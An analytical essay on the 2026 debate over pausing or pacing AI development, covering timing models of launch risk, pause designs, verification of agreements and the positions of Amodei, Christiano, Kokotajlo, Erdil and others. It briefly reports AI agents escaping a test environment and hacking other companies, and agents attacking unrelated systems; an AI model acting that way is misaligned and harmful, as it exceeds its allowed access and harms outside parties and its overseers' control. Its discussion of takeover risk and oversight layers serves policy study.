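| One American company | Another American company | 0–2 months | 20–16% |
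| All American companies | A Chinese developer | 3–7 months | 15–13% |
| Every developer | None | As long as the agreement holds | 10.5% after 16 months |

A leading company could get most of the extra time it needs if other American companies joined it in a pause. This would gain several months without any agreement with China.

These times assume that today's leads persist until AGI and that rivals learn nothing from the leader. If a rival normally gets half its progress by copying the leader's methods, it would take twice as long to catch up once the leader stopped, so a three-month lead would last six months. But a rival that stole the finished model would catch up immediately.

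On the same schedule, a three-month pause once AGI is available cuts launch risk by 26 percent. If safety work before AGI lowers that risk by 5 percent a year, a three-month pause now cuts it by only about 1 percent. A company that uses up its lead by pausing now may have no lead left for a pause once AGI is available.

After the rival catches up, it might launch first if the leader keeps waiting. Suppose the leader has paused for three months, which has lowered its launch risk to 14.8 percent. Another month would lower it to 13.8 percent. If the rival's launch would carry a 30 percent risk, the extra month is worthwhile only if the chance of being beaten during it is below about 6 percent. If the rival's risk would be 20 percent, the limit is about 16 percent. It therefore makes sense for a leader to wait longer if its rivals are careful, which gives it a reason to share safety research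 with them.

Companies seem to accept much of this reasoning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a petition in July 2026 that described slowing down alone as unworkable. But short pauses do happen. OpenAI paused model training that summer after its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

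### Three kinds of pause and how they fail

Bostrom finds a pause by a single frontrunner relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. If the danger is obvious by the time a competitor catches up, the competitor might agree to stop as well. But close competition leaves little time for a pause, as the table above shows.

A government moratorium can cover every company in a country and last longer. But a national security exemption could push the work into the military, with more attention to weapons and less public oversight, and make a coup easier. Bostrom thinks officials who impose a moratorium for technical reasons will probably lift it more readily than a political movement that has made the whole idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead allow AGI once it meets certain safety standards, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could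 write them precisely enough.

An international ban could avoid the military exemption if it covered all new frontier systems. It is also the pause most likely to become permanent, because development would stop everywhere. Strict enforcement might grow into a system of global control, while weak enforcement would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. Bostrom also suggests a more modest pause for when American and Chinese projects are level, in which both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

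Any of these pauses can come too early and leave people less willing to pause again. People who expect AGI in 2046 have more reason to worry about this than people who expect it in 2028, because by their forecast a pause in 2027 would be 19 years early rather than one. People whose warnings go unheeded also lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

Several other failures come from the campaign for a pause, or from its design:

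- Governments may conclude that AI is strategically vital and compete harder.
- AI companies may close ranks, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers.
- Badly designed rules may keep researchers busy with paperwork that makes nothing safer.
- A recession caused by the pause may make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

Unused chips and better algorithms can also pile up during a pause. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the length of the list is little evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. He also says that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might help, for instance if governments funded more safety research as a compromise.

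### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

The usual objection to any pause short of an international one is that a rival would win the race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind this objection also make winning unlikely to be worthwhile. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

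If so, a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the leader finished. The rival could steal the leader's work instead of going to war, but then the leader would gain no advantage. The rival also wouldn't attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

Loss of control would be more likely too. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to improve very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and AI is hardest to control when it improves suddenly. Even a leader that avoided both dangers would have given a few people power over everyone else in their country, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it had raced to protect it.

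This argument applies mainly if superintelligence follows soon after AGI. If it takes 15 years, a lead of a few months probably gives nobody a decisive advantage, so there is less to gain by racing and less reason for anyone to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that many governments would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but also make them careless about losing control. AI is also harder to count than missiles, the paper notes, so two states could each believe they were ahead and likely to win a war. According to the paper, China doesn't yet appear bent on racing. If so, an American sprint could provoke it into doing so.

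Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Their example has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The published table swaps the 0s and 2s, apparently by mistake, since that would make cooperating best whatever the other state did.) If p is the chance that the other state cooperates, cooperating is worth 10p and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 percent.

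Another of their examples shows why a rational government might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers equally disastrous. The United States would then do better to build. If an agreement reduced the 20 percent to below 10, the United States would do better to hold back, so the agreement would only have to make cheating unlikely enough, not impossible.

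### How states could verify an agreement

Arms control is rare partly because a state that lets inspectors see enough to prove it is keeping an agreement may also expose secrets that an enemy could use. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that agreements work best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. They think agreements on AI in general would fail both tests, but that one limited to superintelligence could pass.

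Their main reason is size. With current methods, a superintelligence project would need some of the largest data centres in the world, which satellites and other intelligence systems can find without anyone's permission. They suggest several further layers of checking:

- whistleblowers inside the projects;
- outside auditors;
- controls built into the chips themselves;
- keeping training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors needn't see the latter.

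No single layer has to be reliable if cheaters would have to get past all of them.

However, finding a data centre is easier than knowing what its chips are doing. The companies closest to superintelligence are civilian, and they use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers. If AI did the research itself, much of an intelligence explosion would consist of running many copies of an existing model, which could look like ordinary business from outside. Inspectors would then need access to the work inside, which would again raise the problem of protecting secrets.

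The forecasts affect how good verification has to be. If inspectors need three months to notice a secret project, the cheater can work undetected for a quarter of a one-year gap but less than 2 percent of a 15-year one. A later arrival date also leaves more time to build inspection systems and negotiate access. But Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. Both developments are more likely by 2046 than by 2028.

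## What people with different forecasts recommend

In late 2026, the best-known calls for a slowdown came from people who expect AGI within a few years. They disagree about how much to slow down, and some others who expect AGI just as soon want no slowdown. The table gives six positions.

| | Forecast | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Near arrival, short gap | Pause AI research now, then negotiate a slowdown with China |
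| Paul Christiano | A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Pause work on better algorithms until AI companies are secure |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | No particular date | Ban superintelligence internationally |
| Dario Amodei | Near arrival, and a short gap unless someone intervenes | Limit the speed of development by law, without a pause |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation around 2040, with some chance of a much earlier explosion | Don't pause yet |
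| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Gradual change over decades | Make society more resilient instead of restricting who can build AI |

### Pausing or banning

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, with superintelligence perhaps a year later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so the United States probably can't slow down for that long on its own.

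The group therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race, and try to slow China down too. The pause is risky because it uses up some of the lead the United States would need if the talks failed.

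Christiano argues for pausing now mainly on security grounds. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as being that pressing ahead as fast as possible carries a 50 percent chance of disaster.

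Christiano expects that developers will need to slow down at some point during an intelligence explosion, but slowing down wouldn't delay superintelligence if China could steal their models or methods. He therefore wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect both. The pause could end before anyone solved alignment. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI will find a solution during the explosion, when better security would give people a chance to stop and check it.

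In 2023, Christiano thought safety work done close to a catastrophe was especially valuable, which was a reason to save delay for later. He now thinks superintelligence could be a year away, so that time has nearly come, and a later pause may be impossible without the security work.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They think this outcome is easier to predict than its date. The basic timing model shows why the date matters so little to them. If launch risk today were 99 percent and fell by 1 percent a year, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would do best to wait nearly 240 years, so it would hardly matter whether superintelligence was otherwise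 due in 2029 or 2061.

People who support a global pause disagree about whether one company should pause first. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that mainly ask companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

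In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited plan. A company would stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than defining one for the whole industry. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals had responded, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. But if the attempt failed, the company would lose only the months it had paused.

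People also disagree about whether development would ever restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, that investment depends on momentum, and that a pause would probably frighten investors away and cause an "AI winter". For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

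Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely because people will hardly forget about something so valuable. She compares worrying about one to refusing to put out a fire on your own clothes in case you can never get warm again. Her argument is stronger as far as humanity as a whole is concerned, since humanity would lose little by waiting even if investors fled for 20 years. The case against pausing therefore depends on the halt being permanent. But the delay would be a serious loss for people now alive, many of whom would die during those 20 years.

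### How Amodei came to favour pacing

Amodei's position changed because he came to think researchers could make use of extra time. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn an almost endless amount from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

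Two developments made him want to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. A group of AI agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could do enormous damage. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

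Some evidence suggests that AI can help them use the time. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in about the same time, five to seven days. However, the problem had a measurable score, which many questions about superintelligence lack.

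Amodei doesn't give a number for "greatly", but halving the risk is a reasonable reading. Safety work would then have to lower launch risk by 50 percent to do it in one year, or by 29 percent a year to do it in two. Those rates are far above the 5 or 10 percent a year that Bostrom assumes for work before AGI, and closer to what he assumes for the first 16 months with a finished AGI. So Amodei is treating today's models as a fairly good substitute for a finished AGI. Lifland evidently doesn't, and this disagreement about the rate of safety progress explains much of the difference between a year or two and "many years".

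Under the September plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where coordination might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

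In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought AI could be built safely.

### The November proposals

The second essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists its five parts:

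- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
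- Models above certain capability thresholds could go ahead only if safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it straight away. Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

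The effect of such a wait depends on the length of the gap. Suppose superintelligence is ten model generations beyond AGI, and researchers need each generation to build the next. Ten waits would then add at most the following:

| Wait after each generation | Total added | One-year gap becomes | 15-year gap becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 months | 1.4 years | 15.4 years |
| 60 days | 20 months | 2.6 years | 16.6 years |
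| 90 days | 30 months | 3.5 years | 17.5 years |

The true figures would be lower, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. But a fixed wait still slows an explosion a lot and gradual progress very little, so people with different forecasts could support the same rule. Someone who is sure the gap will be long should expect the wait to make almost no difference.

Rivals that the law doesn't cover are a bigger problem when the gap is short. Two or three waits of 60 to 90 days each would use up most or all of a seven-month lead over China. Amodei's speed limit would then need Chinese agreement in the case he designed it for, unless export controls or better security also slowed Chinese developers. He asks for tighter export controls, and his September plan includes talks with China, but the November law is domestic.

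Anthropic has also slowed itself down. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will use the time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.

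Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large share of such a lead, but a modest amount of time for research. Even if safety work halved the risk every year, six weeks of it would lower the risk by only about 8 percent. If it cut the risk by 10 percent a year, six weeks would lower it by about 1 percent. Better protection against theft could be worth more than either figure implies, for the reasons Christiano gives.

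OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want evolving limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on ability would stop development at a certain level until governments chose to raise it, provided that they could measure intelligence well enough to enforce the limit.

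### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Amodei's September essay links its goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. The letter asks the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone could support building these tools without believing that anyone should slow down yet, which may help explain why more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed. The request also suits people who are unsure of their forecasts, because the tools would take time to build and would be useful whether AGI came in 2028 or 2035.

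Scientific American reported that Anthropic had made a similar suggestion earlier in the year, for "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

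- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is also voluntary. It says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord still has some bearing on pace, because an agreement to slow down needs someone inside each company who can check whether the company is complying. Outside auditors could do this if a law gave them the power.

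### Objections to pacing

Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Amodei's September proposal within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not, and Parekh writes that Washington then called it a hoax. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

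David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry bends the rules in its own favour. Leading companies can more easily afford testing and embedded evaluators than a newcomer can, and a speed limit would protect whoever was ahead when it took effect. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by exempting companies far from the frontier, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it began to compete. The objection is a reason to write the rules carefully and to let someone other than the leading companies write them, but it has little bearing on whether slower development would be safer.

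Competition with China is a stronger objection, and it gets stronger as the gap gets shorter, because a few months' lead then matters more. Amodei accepts much of this objection, so he rejects a pause and wants to keep advanced chips from China. Slowing all American companies down would shorten their lead over China, even if it eased competition among them.

Other critics doubt that Amodei means it. When Anthropic suggested its global mechanism, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" and that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The six-week delay is evidence against this view, since Anthropic gives something up whatever its rivals do. However, the concession is small and Anthropic was ahead when it made it, so a much better test will come if Anthropic falls behind.

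The AI Futures Project considers pacing a step in the right direction but far too weak. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to think domestic measures could make the risk "very small" and that he barely mentions international coordination. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* similarly argued that Anthropic's earlier warning understated both the dangers of self-improving AI and the barriers to controlling it.

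These proposals also raise the question of who should decide, since most come from company heads, who would gain or lose a great deal from the decision. Amodei says society must have a say and wants Congress to set minimum rules that states can strengthen. Parekh's follow-up, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which could make such a law more likely. Grace thinks many of the people around her are too afraid of involving the public. If pacing gains only a year or two, though, legislators will need much of that time to decide how to use it.

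### Long gaps and slow adoption

People who expect AGI soon, followed by a long gap, the group Cotra had in mind in Planned Obsolescence, have much less reason to slow down. Those who think AGI will add at most half a percentage point to economic growth can treat it like any other useful invention and deal with problems as they appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a view of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. New methods may arrive quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and people and institutions have to adopt the products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

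Some people who expect AI to take decades to transform society recommend that governments make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those developers failed. They argue that governments will have time to learn from early failures, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do a lot of harm and little good.

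This view is mainly about how quickly the rest of society changes, so AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute it. It is weakest when applied to AI companies, which adopt AI quickly. Anthropic's engineers didn't take decades to hand most of their coding to Claude. If AI companies can automate their own research while hospitals and factories are still learning to use the previous year's models, the gap could be short even though most of the economy looked normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on resilience would still be good, but governments might have only months to follow it.

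If AGI is 20 years away but superintelligence will follow it within about a year, slowing today's companies achieves little. It makes more sense to prepare for that dangerous year by developing inspection methods and deciding in advance who would have the authority to halt development.

### The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate but found they agreed on a lot.

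Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the intelligence explosion. Erdil gives it about a 20 percent chance before 2029, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Erdil said the difference depends on whether better software alone can set off a long run of progress on a fixed stock of chips, and he doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that it can. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research in 2027, and that its current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear quickly.

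Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's description of his view. He expects that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless AI companies slow down substantially, not that everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years.

Both men thought even the lower odds were high enough that the world needs a proper plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. They differed over how well AI would treat people once it is far more numerous and capable than they are. They also differed over how reassuring it is that current AI mostly seems nice, which doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives.

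Erdil nevertheless thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's subtitle gives one reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." By his forecast, the public will probably learn a lot from more capable AI before the dangerous period begins. By Kokotajlo's forecast, that period may start next year, so waiting for people to understand could mean waiting too long. At least one of them will have to revise his forecast soon, because for 2027 Erdil predicts robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

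### Do dates or estimates of danger matter more?

Surveys don't establish whether beliefs about when AGI will arrive or beliefs about whether people can control AI better predict someone's preferred pace. The 2023 survey of AI researchers doesn't report preferred pace separately for those who expect AGI early and late. The 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals is more suggestive. It found two broad camps, divided by whether they saw AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent rather than by when they expected it to arrive, and the camps differed over how important AI safety was. But the sample was small, and people who believe AI is uncontrollable don't necessarily support a pause.

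The timing models can at least show how much each belief should matter. Suppose an intelligence explosion brings superintelligence around 2029 with some probability, and superintelligence otherwise arrives in 2043, which is consistent with Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. Suppose also that safety work lowers launch risk by 10 percent a year, background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, and death rates among people alive today rise with age as before. The table shows the effect of delaying superintelligence by one year from whichever date is correct.

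| Chance of superintelligence around 2029 | Launch risk today | Change in humanity's chance of survival | Change in average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | +0.5 points | −7 years |
| 50% | 20% | +0.8 points | About 0 |
| 20% | 50% | +1.3 points | +5 years |
| 50% | 50% | +2.1 points | +19 years |

For humanity as a whole, a year's delay helps in every row of the table. The delay is about 1.7 times as valuable at even odds as at Erdil's odds, and about 2.7 times as valuable at a launch risk of 50 percent as at 20 percent. For people alive today, the forecast can determine whether delay helps. At a launch risk of 20 percent, they lose from the delay on Erdil's odds and roughly break even on 50-50 odds. At 50 percent, they gain on either forecast.

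People also disagree about danger more than these rows suggest, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 5 to 75 percent. The AI Futures Project and Amodei both think dangerous AI could be very close, so their disagreement can't be mainly about dates. They disagree about how much an extra year or two would improve safety, and about whether the United States could get that time without China.
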